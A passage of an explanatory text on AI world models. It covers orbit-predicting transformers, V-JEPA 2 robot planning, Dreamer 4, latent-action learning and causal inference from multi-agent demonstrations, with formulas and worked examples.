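The same study trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. They gave it a small number of correct forces and trained it further to predict the rest.

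The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies, so distance had no effect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

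Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They trained new models on ordinary coordinates, added some noise so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions a model could use.

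| Past positions available | Accuracy of force read from the model (R²) | Accuracy of orbit's shape read from the model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the model is given 100 positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When given only two, it has to work out how the planet is accelerating. The model given 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise.

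The ranking could be reversed for planning. If a spacecraft in a circular orbit fires its engine and increases its speed by 42%, it will escape. A model that continues the old ellipse will keep predicting a circle until it has enough new positions, while a model based on forces can use the new velocity immediately. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation, and their data included no engine burns. If they are right, someone who chose between the two models by their accuracy on recordings would pick the wrong one for planning, as they would have with the driving networks that could use the car's recent path.

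### From video to robot control

Unlike the taxi and Othello records, which list every action, video usually comes without a record of actions. A model trained only on video can therefore forecast what happens next but can't compare actions. The hospital forecast that left out treatment had the same limitation.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system from Meta that learns mostly from video and then adds actions. Its training and use have four steps:

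1. An encoder, a network that turns video into a numerical summary, trains on more than a million hours of internet video. Part of each clip is hidden, and a second network has to predict the summary of the hidden part from the rest. Because it predicts summaries instead of pixels, the system can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which include the arm's movements. The predictor takes the current summary and an action, and outputs the next summary.
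3. To plan, the system receives an image of the goal. It tries out possible sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for one whose predicted result is close to the summary of the goal image.
4. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Planning again after each action limits the damage from prediction errors. In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, models trained without noise made small errors at first, but the errors grew quickly when the models continued from their own predictions, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

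Assran and colleagues used the system to control robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms could grasp unfamiliar objects and move them to new places without rewards or task-specific training. The planner needed to be given intermediate goals for these tasks, so it didn't work out the whole sequence of stages itself.

The system plans with a new predictor, which learned the effects of the arm's movements entirely from the 62 hours of robot recordings, even though these amount to about 0.006% of the hours of video. The encoder, trained on the video, describes scenes in a way that apparently makes those effects easy to learn. But as Assran and colleagues note, the planner can't take account of anything the encoder leaves out.

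On a test of anticipating what someone in a kitchen will do next, the model's top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best system. These are observational predictions about other people, not about the robot's own actions.

### Practising inside a model

An agent can also use a world model to generate simulated experience and train a policy on it, as Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. It then doesn't have to compare imagined outcomes each time it chooses an action. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, learned this way to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps. It learned from recordings of other players and practice inside its own model, without playing the real game during training. Only a small part of the video had to include the players'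 actions. A policy trained this way will exploit any mistake in the model that makes a bad action look good, and the agent can't discover the mistake until it plays the real game.

Later systems change what the model has to predict. Kori and Russo describe ResDreamer, a 2026 relative of the Dreamer systems that puts information relevant to decisions ahead of realistic images. World-action models predict actions and observations together. Zhu explains the idea with a joint probability. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o the next observation, then

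P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a) = P(o | h) × P(a | h, o)

A model that has learned the joint probability contains a policy, P(a | h), and a prediction of what follows each action, P(o | h, a). It also contains a forecast that is not conditioned on the action, P(o | h), and an inverse model, P(a | h, o), which gives the probability of each action given its result.

This is efficient, but P(o | h, a) is an interventional prediction only if the recorded actions meet the conditions discussed earlier. An agent that chose its actions with the inverse model could also gamble like the return-conditioned policy.

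### Guessing the actions from the frames

An inverse model can also help with video that has no recorded actions. In latent-action learning, one network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code. A second network has to reconstruct the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code. The code therefore has to contain whatever is hardest to predict from the earlier frame, which in a video game is often the button the player pressed. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned controls for computer-generated games from unlabelled video in this way. For a robot, a small set of recordings with known actions can then show which codes correspond to which movements.

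This training does not separate what the person did from other causes of change. Suppose that in a video of someone moving a cup, other people sometimes walk through the background. If the code has room for only one yes-or-no fact, recording whether somebody walked in may reduce the error more than recording which way the cup moved, because a person covers more of the image. A planner that treated the code as its own action would then plan as if it could make someone walk in. A longer code could record both facts, but the planner might still treat the visitor as something it controls.

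Chance causes a similar problem even when nothing else is moving. If a robot pushes a ball towards a hole and the ball goes in half the time, the code for a successful push will differ from the code for a miss, because the later frames differ. A planner that selects the successful code will predict success every time. ESPER, the repaired version of the return-conditioned policy, avoids this kind of optimism by penalising labels that help to predict the next state, whereas latent-action learning trains its codes to help predict that state.

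The labelled recordings offer a way out, if the planner uses them to find how likely each code z is after each real action, instead of matching each action to a single code. It can then average over the codes:

P(o | do(a), h) = Σ_z P(o | h, z) P(z | h, a)

In the ball example, a push leads to the successful code half the time and to the other code the rest of the time, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula requires that the action affect the next observation only through the code, and that the labelled actions be unconfounded. The labelled set must also be large enough to estimate these probabilities, which takes more data than naming each code.

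### Recordings of several agents

In many recordings, the other causes of change are people with plans of their own. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, instead of when the light turns green. When agents coordinate, their shared intentions also make it hard for a world model to identify whose action had which effect.

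Suppose two robots can each press a button, and only robot B's button opens a door. In half of the recordings, the robots plan to go through the door and both press their buttons. In the other half, they don't plan to go through, and neither presses. In the recordings, the door therefore opens every time robot A presses its button. If someone made A press regardless of the plan, the door would open only half the time, when B pressed too.

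Ghosh's theorem applies the back-door formula to this situation, with the other agents' actions in place of severity:

P(next state | do(aᵢ), h) = Σ P(next state | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, h) P(a₋ᵢ | h)

Here aᵢ is one agent's action, a₋ᵢ stands for all the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over every combination of those actions. The agents' hidden intentions can be left out because they are assumed to affect the next state only through the agents' actions.

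The formula can't be used on the robots' original recordings because A never presses alone in them. Ghosh therefore has the demonstrators act at random some of the time. Each agent follows the expert policy with probability 1 − σ and otherwise picks an action without regard to the plan. If σ is 0.2 and the random choice is a coin toss, A will press alone in 9% of the recordings. The door will still open in 82% of the cases where A presses, so a simple prediction from A's action would remain badly wrong. But the formula now gives the correct 50%, because the recordings include cases where A presses alone and the door stays shut.

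Ghosh tested the method on three simulated coordination tasks with two to four agents. As σ increased, the learned causal graphs became more accurate, and the models' prediction errors after the agents switched to adversarial behaviour fell by up to a factor of 100. A theoretical limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of σ, so quadrupling the randomness halves it.

The method requires making the demonstrators act at random, which is impossible for existing video and would be dangerous with cars in traffic.

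Ghosh also compared 1,240 trained models to test whether a better causal graph improved their predictions. Graph quality and prediction accuracy were correlated, but only because more randomness improved both. Among models trained with the same level of randomness (σ), the correlation disappeared, and a model with no graph predicted as well as one that used the learned graph. The graph did help when agents could see only part of the state or when the environment's layout was new, but models with an incorrect graph did worse than models with no graph.
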